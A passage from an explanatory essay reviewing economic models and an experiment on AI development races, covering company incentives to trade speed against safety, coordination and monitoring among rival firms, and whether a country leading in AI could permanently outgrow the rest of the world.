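| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four racing companies | 95% | 15 | 81% |

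Reducing the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent requires more than four years of extra delay. If governments would tolerate only one extra year, the best common rule would still leave a nearly even chance of catastrophe.

The contest for the prize seems to cause most of the extra danger, but its share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If the companies first stopped ignoring the harm to one another, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two causes strengthen each other, because a company that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same gain. The average of the two orders is 65 percent, which is a fairer summary than 91 percent.

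### Restraint by one company

If one company alone adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent research share, its two rivals reduce research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if all three companies followed it. With one competitor doing almost no research, the hurdle for the other two falls only slightly, from about 8.3 to 7.5 percent by Gan's formulas.

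The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale where each company's expected payoff in the three-way race is 100, Gan's equations give each about 330 if all three follow the common rule. A company that broke the rule alone and returned to 50 percent research would get about 470. A company that held back alone would get about 79, while each of its rivals would get about 210. Each company therefore has reason to support a binding rule but also to break a voluntary one.

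This conclusion depends partly on the companies choosing one speed for the whole period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to each other at every moment, and under some conditions they slow down together.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a news article about their paper, reports that rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach. In Gan's model, whether rivals follow a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured. They slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times B, and speed up if it is worth less. With three companies the threshold is 3B, exactly the prize Gan assumed, so a small slowdown by one company has almost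 no effect on the others.

### More companies, or fewer

In both models, more companies make the race more dangerous. Gan gives each new company its own full set of chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the companies, and find that when more companies share the pool, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety.

They also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise its developer gains 60. A firm that builds AGI first then expects −20 on average. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it expects −50, because the catastrophe would hurt it too. Each firm would therefore prefer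 that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it first than let a rival do so.

The effect of limiting computing power depends on the same threshold. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms that expect to gain from AGI have a reason to protect that gain. In that case, a limit on chips could make the AGI that eventually arrives more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. But a single merged company would face less pressure to serve its customers well.

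### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds that if every company published all its research findings immediately, the companies would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. No company could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would also speed up all three equally, so they would share both the hazard it added and the time it saved. The hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent.

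In practice, companies publish more slowly and less completely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap measures how long others take to match a capability, which isn't quite the same as a publishing delay. In Gan's contest, a company that kept a discovery secret for four months and turned all of that time into a head start would multiply its odds by 1.35, so part of the reason to race would remain.

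Publishing research also carries dangers that Gan leaves out. The findings would reach foreign rivals, and criminals could use them. The model's hazard includes loss of control over AI but not this criminal misuse. Real companies might also save money by letting others do the research, which the model doesn't account for, so complete openness could slow them for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Why a larger safety budget may disappoint

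Regulators could require more safety work without limiting speed. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. With the same safety budget and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

The budget has limited effect partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the amount used, so five times the budget speeds up learning by only about 62 percent. Safer research also makes speed less dangerous, so the companies raise their research share from 50 percent to 75, the most the rule allows. Gan's other cases suggest that the risk would have been about 46 percent if they had kept that share at 50 percent. Racing faster therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the safety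 gain.

Gan is pessimistic about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, audits can lower risk by making companies do more or better safety work, but they barely change the gain from getting ahead.

That conclusion is reasonable for audits that only check how much safety work a company does. It does not apply to an auditor who can stop a company from training or using a dangerous model, because that power limits the company's speed. Gan's calibration itself relies on such a case. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, judged that the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

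### Where growth enters the race

The effect of faster growth on the race depends on how the profits are divided. Growth adds pressure if it increases what the winner gets relative to everyone else. If the prize were 9B instead of 3B, companies would put 95 percent of their chips into research, and the risk would be 81 percent. If it were only B, they would put in 8.4 percent, and the risk would be 49 percent. But if growth multiplied both the prize and the value of every company's own business by ten, π would stay at one half, and the companies would race at the same speed.

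If AI progress were faster, each month of lead would also mean a larger gap in capability, so κ could be higher. Doubling κ raises the risk to 81 percent, and halving it lowers the risk to 49 percent.

A boom would probably also raise interest rates. At an interest rate of 25 percent a year, a month's delay costs about 1.9 percent instead of 0.25 percent. The hurdle would rise to about 13 percent under racing and to 1.9 percent under the common rule. Gan's other cases imply that even companies acting together would then accept a risk somewhere between 12 and 33 percent.

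The supply of chips has the opposite effect, at least for a company that wants to pause. Suppose one company pauses for a year at the start and then resumes at full speed. Its stock of chips quadruples during the pause, so it then covers the whole distance in about 11 months instead of 18. It finishes only about five months later than it would have without the pause, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 25 percent. A year's pause therefore sets a company back less than it might seem, though the company then passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster.

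A company's stock of chips cannot keep doubling every six months for long. That pace is fourfold growth a year, which is also how fast Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's is growing threefold. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Over the 69 months of Gan's common rule, a company's stock of chips would grow about 2,900-fold. Even if chip prices fell by 15 percent a year, as Sytsma assumed, a company starting from Anthropic's budget would end up spending about $45 trillion a year, well above US GDP.

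Only an enormous economic boom could pay for that, and the common rule would delay the AI most likely to cause one. With fewer chips, 0.06 percent of them would support much less research and the period would last longer, so the figure of 69 months should not be taken literally. The effect of the prize is less sensitive to this assumption. When Gan lets computing power double only every 20 months, removing the contest first still closes 89 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

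### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and the companies' 50 percent research share is also an assumption. Gan then set κ so that 50 percent would be the companies' best choice. The model therefore shows how strong the reward for being first must be if companies race at this speed, but it cannot show that they do.

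That reward depends heavily on the assumed risk. To explain why companies go so fast, the contest has to contribute 7.5 percent a month if the risk is 75 percent, but only about 1 percent a month if it is 25 percent. In the 25 percent case, the common rule would cut the risk to 3.8 percent, and the prize would explain 44 percent of the difference on average, slightly less than the hazard externality. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no prize is needed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push research to 50 percent or more.

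Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys do not assume a rapid takeoff, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest another explanation for a race. The companies in the model all know the true risk, whereas real executives may be going fast because they believe the danger is small. If so, better evidence of danger would slow them down more than a smaller prize would.

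Leaving customers out of the payoff probably makes the race look faster than it would be. With four companies, each puts 95 percent of its chips into research and 5 percent into safety, leaving none for customers. A real company that did this would lose the income it needs to buy more chips, and its investors might object long before that. The common rule also maximises only the companies' own payoffs, so it leaves out what customers would lose through delay and what everyone outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe.

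The calibration fails if the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50 percent research the companies' best choice. If κ stays at 0.075, companies in a 12-month scenario choose 95 percent research. Gan's study is a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all the output. The hurdles and arrival dates are easy to recompute from the formulas, but the catastrophe probabilities require the full simulation.

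### Does being first pay?

Recent competition gives some evidence about the reward for a lead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and Epoch's count in July 2026, and that the typical leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

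In Gan's contest, a seven-week head start would raise a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to only about 36 percent. Economist Brad DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, where he suggests that the market is no longer winner-take-all if the top model's edge has shrunk from 26 to 6 percent. If he is right, κ or the prize may be smaller than Gan assumes, and companies have less to gain from cutting corners.

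However, the count includes times when a company replaced its own top model and so kept the lead. In Epoch's table of scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro appear to have succeeded one another at the top between December 2025 and April 2026. Some of the other changes at the top may be noise. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, with margins of error of several points.

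Leads could also last seven weeks because the reward for being first is very strong and every company spends heavily to regain the top place. The index doesn't measure the profits from being first, and it leaves out models that companies keep for their own research. Today's leads are also weak evidence about Gan's prize, which a company wins by reaching a much higher level of AI, perhaps after a period of rapid acceleration. The evidence gives some reason to doubt that a lead of a few weeks is worth much today. Even if κ were therefore half of Gan's value, the risk in the model would still be 49 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule.

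### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push companies towards safety when customers or courts punish accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Each accident loses the agency money or damages its reputation, and both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training to make accidents rarer.

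An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. In a simple example using Tsoy's formulas, two agencies sell services that are close substitutes. If one lowers its cost per sale from 0.50 to 0.45, its profit before safety spending rises by 36 percent. If both do, each gains only 21 percent. The rest of the 36 percent comes at the rival's expense, so agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

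The same force makes Gan's companies race. In both models, a company does more of whatever takes business from its rivals, which is arriving early in Gan's model and making a product with fewer accidents in Tsoy's.

AI developers resemble Tsoy's provider more than the agencies. The provider may spend too little on safety training because the training helps every agency while its fees recover only part of that benefit. A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model, though a strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

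Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller, more frequent errors, so the model does not contradict Gan's. A travel agency can count the complaints about two chatbots and buy the better one. It can't compare the developers' chances of losing control of a future system this way, and buying from one developer would not protect the agency if the other lost control.

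## When rival companies would slow down together

Unlike the companies in Gan's model, real companies watch each other and change their plans. If a company knows that its rival will speed up as soon as it does, speeding up may not be profitable, and two companies that care only about profit might both slow down without a government forcing them to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when this would happen.

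### The growth that a slower firm gives up

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A year at full speed adds one unit to a firm's capability. Safety research advances at its own constant rate g. At g = 0.5, safety researchers need two years to make safe what a firm can build in one. The level that safety research has reached is called the safety threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below this threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

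Until then, a firm's yearly profit is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how fast profit rises with the firm's own capability, and β how fast it falls with the rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. If both race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β a year. If both keep to the pace of safety research, it grows at only g(α − β). At a discount rate r, all future profit is worth the following number of years of current profit:

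pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

The *effective hazard*, h, is the constant hazard that would cost a firm as much as the actual, possibly rising hazard of a race that starts at the threshold. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up by pacing. Suppose g is 0.5, the discount rate is 10 percent, and α − β is 0.04. Pacing is then worth 12.5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years if the effective hazard is 1 percent a year and 11.1 years if it is 3 percent, and the two are equal at 2 percent. If faster growth raises α − β to 0.08, the hazard has to reach 4 percent before pacing pays. If profits grew by 30 percent a year in a race, it would have to reach 15 percent. (The discount rate would then have to exceed 30 percent, because otherwise the value of endless growth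 would be infinite.)

Faster capability research has a similar effect. If AI doubled the firms' top speed while safety research kept its old pace, profit in the first example would grow by 8 percent a year under racing and still 2 percent under pacing. The required hazard would triple, from 2 to 6 percent. Faster safety research lowers the required hazard. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the growth that the firms give up, which would exactly offset a doubling of α − β.

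The effect of extra profit on restraint depends on where the profit comes from. In Gan's model, companies race harder when the winner's prize grows relative to everyone's ordinary business. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a fiercer contest can make joint restraint easier. If β is nearly as large as α, the firms' efforts almost cancel out, so racing adds little to either firm's profit and even a small hazard is enough to justify pacing. Restraint is hardest when AI progress makes the whole industry more profitable, as it would in a growth boom.

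### Racing, pacing, or either

When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own progress but gains from the rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down alone gets no such compensation, so it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth instead of (1 − g)(α − β). These two costs divide the possible hazards into three regions, shown here for g = 0.5:

| Effective hazard per year | Only racing is stable | Racing and pacing are both stable | Only pacing is stable |
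|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.10, β = 0.06 | below 2% | 2% to 5% | above 5% |
| α = 0.14, β = 0.06 | below 4% | 4% to 7% | above 7% |

The firms in the first row could settle on pacing at a hazard of 3 percent, but they no longer could if growth raised α from 0.10 to 0.14.

In the low-hazard region, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so both would oppose a common speed limit. Yet a hazard just under 2 percent a year adds up to a 33 percent chance of disaster over twenty years. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and if they also counted harm to other people, pacing would become stable at lower hazards.

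The middle region is a coordination problem like the stag hunt in the first section. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader loses only about 1.5 percent of its value by slowing down when its rival never will, but that is enough to make the leader race. The credible commitment to caution that the University of Chicago article recommends could help here by persuading a rival that the slowdown will last.

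If its rival always races, a leading firm gains from slowing down temporarily only in the high-hazard region. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so the leader can remove the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up.

Even then, firms may start slowing down too late. Suppose both are already above the safety threshold, with the values in the table's first row, a discount rate of 10 percent and a constant hazard of 3 percent. The danger continues during a pause because researchers don't yet know how to make the existing systems safe. By the paper's formulas, pausing earns the firms more than racing on only if safety research can catch up within about 2.6 years, which means the firms are at most 1.3 years of full-speed work ahead of it.

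The most profitable arrangement is not always the safest. If profit rises steeply enough with a firm's own capability, both firms can earn more by taking turns pushing ahead of the threshold than by steady pacing. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because it will get its own turn later.

### Why hidden progress makes cheating pay

If both firms can see each other's progress, each keeps to the safety pace because the other would respond to any departure by racing forever. A firm that cheats gains no head start, since its rival begins racing at once, so it gets only the value of a race. That is lower than the value of pacing whenever the hazard is above the lower cutoff.

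Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company uses a new model only internally for a fixed period, L, before deploying it, and that the profit, the danger and the rival's knowledge all arrive at deployment. A company that secretly races for L years builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead.

With the same example values, cheating is worth 16.7 − 5.6·e^(−0.06L) years of current profit and pacing is worth 12.5, so cheating is more profitable if the lag L exceeds about 4.8 years. This limit shrinks quickly as the hazard nears the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 2.1 percent instead of 3, it is five months. If all the yearly rates in the 3 percent example were five times as high, including the hazard and the discount rate, the limit would fall to less than one year.

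If firms see each other's internal progress only after too long a lag, their coordination problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve. They need to see that progress sooner, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside each company, could make this possible. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain joint pacing despite any lag, and below the lower cutoff they cannot sustain it however open they are.

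This gives inspection a use that Gan's model leaves out. When rivals can react, an auditor makes a secret lead harder to build just by reporting how far along each company is. But the auditor would have to see models during development, because testing them shortly before release would leave most of the lag before rivals can react.

The model makes agreement look easier than it would be, because both firms in it know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. In practice, if a company believed its next AI system was safe, a rival that disagreed would think it was cheating, and under the threat above, one disagreement would start a permanent race. The model also has only two firms, and safety research advances at the same rate whatever they spend on it. Nobody has measured α, β, g or h for AI companies, so the model cannot show which region they are in.

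### How far firms go when stopping is permanent

In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms develops a technology at full speed until it stops, after which it cannot resume. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the more advanced firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, because a rival's progress never weakens its reason to continue. It goes no further than a firm would if it always believed its rival was about to stop. At that point, further progress is not worth the danger even to a firm that would have the lead to itself, and whichever firm stops there knows that the other will see this and stop too.

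Firms can coordinate perfectly on when to stop and still stop far too late, because the ceiling itself can be very dangerous. In one example with illustrative values, firms divide a market according to their capability, the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and rises exponentially, and a firm's market becomes 30 percent more valuable with each year of its own progress. By the paper's formulas, a monopolist would stop after 1.9 years, with a 44 percent chance of disaster. The ceiling is at 3.5 years and 78 percent, and both firms reach it in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case. If the firms split customers evenly whatever their capability, they would stop after one year, at 22 percent. Growth also raises the ceiling, which would be at 4.3 years and 89 percent if the market became 60 percent more valuable with each year of progress.

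A race is harder to end when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, because the first firm to stop falls behind while the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, two firms that each expect the other to continue can race forever, which makes disaster certain. With fast detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm still wants to stop second, so both continue past the ceiling, but only for a time roughly proportional to the detection delay.

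All this changes if the danger persists after the firms stop, as it would with a powerful system that remains in use. A firm then lives with the existing hazard whatever it does, so only the additional hazard from going further can restrain it. It stops when the growth in its profit from another year of progress is no more than

(yearly rise in the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard)

At a discount rate of 3 percent and a hazard of 2 percent that rises by one point a year, a firm continues only if doing so would raise its profit by more than 20 percent. If the hazard is already 7 percent and rises equally fast, the threshold is 10 percent. A firm whose profit would grow by 15 percent would stop in the safer world and continue in the more dangerous one, because there it has less expected future profit to lose. In the September model, by contrast, more danger always favours pacing, because a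 pause lets safety research catch up and remove the danger. So what safety research can achieve during a pause matters as much as the size of the danger.

### When faster detection does harm

So far, each firm has known that the other would stop if stopping paid. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be of a kind that never stops. Trust is the probability that a firm gives to its rival being willing to stop. It falls into three zones:

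- With low trust, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With intermediate trust, two willing firms may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what they expect.
- With high trust, it pays to stop first if the rival seems likely to hold out. Two willing firms may still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust grows. If the odds that a rival is willing are three times the minimum for this zone, the chance is at most one in nine.

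Faster detection shifts the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by continuing to develop until its rival has visibly stopped. Two firms that had planned to stop on the same day may then each wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does.

In the paper's main example, the hazard is so high that the chance of disaster in the first year is 63 percent. Consider firms that give each other an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average, they can still manage a simultaneous stop. If it takes between 2.3 years and seven months, every equilibrium is an endless race. Below seven months, they are in the high-trust zone. (These numbers violate a condition stated in the paper, that the discount rate exceed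 α − β. With a discount rate of 30 percent, which satisfies it, the formulas give the same pattern at a trust level of 23 percent.)

Such low trust is enough only because the hazard is extreme. With a hazard of 6 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, even a firm that could detect a stop instantly would need to believe there was at least a 24 percent chance that its rival was willing to stop. If growth raised α to 0.055, the minimum would rise to 28 percent. Monitoring can therefore replace only some of the trust, and a modest improvement in monitoring could undo a fragile agreement. Companies would have less room to wait if they all agreed to stop on a fixed date, with inspectors quickly confirming it, than if each promised to stop once the others had.

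### What paid participants did in a race

These models assume that firms calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence on how people behave. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, with an average age of 28. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

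Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They earned these points:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A half-step lead could therefore be worth far more than all the earlier rounds together. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

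From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option in an average of 64.0 percent of rounds when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had planned in advance to compare only the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found practically no difference. The 10 percent group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small to moderate effect.

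Even that gap may not be due to the level of risk. The researchers added the 10 percent group later and ran the groups on different dates, so participants were not randomly assigned to a risk level. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group facing a 10 percent risk, 23 percent of the group facing 60 percent and 43 percent of the group facing 90 percent. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Attitude to risk, measured by participants' choice among six gambles, did not predict unsafe choices either.

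The rival's last move was a much better predictor. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a participant chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. For someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, that means 70 percent. Being ahead or behind mattered less, and its effect depended on the previous round. The table shows what the fullest regression implies if a participant who is level chooses unsafe half the time after two safe choices:

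| Previous round | One step ahead | Level | One step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose safe | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| Only the rival chose unsafe | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| Only the participant chose unsafe | 49% | 45% | 41% |
| Both chose unsafe | 73% | 69% | 65% |

After two safe choices, falling behind is associated with more unsafe choices, but after two unsafe choices it is associated with fewer. The first effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression omits the participant's first choice in the game. The study's title therefore overstates its evidence. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

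The link with the rival's last move is more robust, but it does not necessarily mean that participants were reacting to that move. An aggressive player may provoke a rival into unsafe choices, which then predict the aggressive player's next move even if that player ignores them. In the planned analysis, which allows some pairs to be more prone to unsafe choices than others, the estimated link is less than half as strong and falls just short of statistical significance.

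### From a £2 prize to a company or a state

We can infer very little about AI companies from the sizes of these effects. A company has months to decide, staff who can work out the odds, and far more than £2 at stake. It also has investors, customers and a reputation, and it can talk to its rivals or to a regulator. A novice who misunderstands the odds in a twenty-minute game might well understand them after a week. States differ even more from the experiment's participants, since they can spy on each other, sign treaties and threaten retaliation in other areas.

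The danger also took a different form in the experiment, where a participant could escape it entirely by letting the other player win. An AI catastrophe could ruin the second-place company too, so holding back would protect that company much less. In that respect, real companies have a stronger reason to race than the participants did. But the large prize for finishing even half a step ahead probably made the experiment more competitive than a market in which several AI companies can earn money at once.

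The tendency to match a rival may carry over from the experiment. A few executives who watch each other closely could fall into the same pattern, and their advisers might strengthen it by treating each of a rival's unsafe steps as proof that restraint has failed. The experiment makes this plausible but cannot show how often it happens.

### Where the theory and the experiment meet

The experimental game has three regions similar to those in Fudenberg and Koh's September model. If players could only choose safe every time or unsafe every time, mutual unsafe play would be the only equilibrium below a maximum risk of about 52 percent. Between 52 and 92 percent, mutual safety would also be an equilibrium, and above 92 percent it would be the only one. The 10 percent group was therefore in the racing region, and the 60 and 90 percent groups were in the middle one. This would explain why unsafe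 choices were somewhat more common at 10 percent and equally common at 60 and 90.

The model fits the results less well if players can also copy each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two copying strategies, one that starts with a safe choice and one that starts with an unsafe choice. In that version, unsafe play is the only equilibrium at both 10 and 60 percent, and the copier that starts safe takes over at 90 percent. The 60 percent group should then have behaved like the 10 percent group, but it behaved like the 90 percent group.

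The models and the experiment agree most on how a rival affects behavior. In the models, a firm holds back because it expects its rival to do so, and in the experiment, the players' choices at least moved together. The models and the experiment disagree about the effect of danger. Two players who always chose unsafe could expect 27 points each at a maximum risk of 60 percent and only 7 at 90 percent, compared with 59 for two who always chose safe. That drop made no visible difference to what participants did. If executives were equally insensitive to risk, a rising hazard would not push them into pacing as it does in the September model.

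The participants could also see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round. In the September model, this openness removes the temptation to build a secret lead, yet participants still chose unsafe more than half the time. Openness makes restraint possible in the middle region, but people also need a reason to expect it, such as a public agreement or a few rounds of good behaviour. The experiment did not vary how soon participants learned of a rival's choice, so it cannot test what the theory predicts about delay. A version that revealed each choice two rounds late, and in which a setback ruined both players, would come much closer to testing this.

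## When a country's early lead in AI becomes permanent

A government has more to fear than a company from falling behind for good, because a company can sue the winner or ask a regulator to break it up, and no such authority exists above states. Steady exponential growth gives little reason for this fear, since two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if growth accelerates, the larger country can pull away. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his answers tentative and doesn't consider military intervention.

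### How accelerating growth widens a gap

Davidson describes each country's output with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. In this equation an economy grows at the rate k·Y, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite after 1/(k·Y0) years. No real economy could get there, but the limit date is a convenient way to measure how far the process has gone.

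Take two economies of size 60 and 40 that neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If k is 0.0005, they start out growing at 3 and 2 percent a year, and their limit dates are 33.3 and 50 years away.

| Years from start | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Yearly growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 3% and 2% |
| 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 6% and 3% |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 3 | 12% and 4% |
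| 30 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 30% and 5% |

After 30 years the larger economy is 90 percent of the way to its limit date and has grown from 1.5 to 6 times the size of the smaller one. Yet the smaller economy always reaches a given size 16.7 years after the larger one did, so it is no further behind in time.

The equation assumes that AI makes growth accelerate, which is disputed, as earlier sections showed. Even if growth accelerates, Davidson gives four reasons why one country might not outgrow the rest.

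### Trade, foreign inputs and precedent

Countries that trade grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world formed one bloc that excluded it, the American share would fall from 25 to about 5 percent, according to the same equation, by the time the bloc was 90 percent of the way to its limit date. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

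Davidson thinks the United States' lead in AI might allow it to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. This only works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times the current American share of a quarter would be 200 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

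However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but argues that a leader could accept a brief loss or withdraw from trade gradually. His argument works if economies are already doubling every few weeks. But in his own equation, a country with a third of the output also grows at a third of the rate. At the growth rates in the table's first row, the cut would push the leader's limit date from 33 years away to 100 years away.

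Outgrowing other partners could also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer never to start. Davidson is less worried about this for a bloc that shares an ideology, or for a single country, because its government can stop part of the country from breaking away.

### Why copying is the strongest objection

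A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it. Japan and South Korea grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that others had already worked out. Followers can copy AI technology in many ways. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it much easier for others to build similar systems, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Countries can also buy robots and take them apart to learn how to build them.

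The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. AI can supply abundant mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would earn the most by selling their AI to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers would build robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the United States richer.

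Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on AI chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

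When progress is fast, the same delay in copying leaves a follower further behind, so copying helps less unless the follower's own AI also speeds it up. How much copying helps therefore depends on how good an AI followers can build or buy while the leader is ahead.

Even a successful leader might later lose its position, because its growth would slow once it reached the limits of what technology can do, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming new resources while it was ahead, above all in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 percent of world output could then take 90 percent of those resources and keep them. This would make a temporary lead permanent, though it depends on technology that nobody has.

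A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. To overtake that total, a company that started with $1 trillion of machines and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI would need those machines to double every month. He estimated a doubling time of about one year for the period just after human-level AI.

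### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Davidson leaves open how strong copying will be. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a contest between copying and the forces that widen a lead. A *decisive economic advantage*, in his terms, is a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer contest it. The model has a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc, and tracks four gaps between them:

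- technology, or how capable their AI is
- deployment, or how widely their economies use it
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy that run it
- other capital

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, a twofold lead becomes a fourfold lead. When hardware is plentiful, two equations decide the outcome once the initial head start has faded:

yearly change in technology gap = p × deployment gap − c × technology gap

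yearly change in deployment gap = q × technology gap − d × deployment gap

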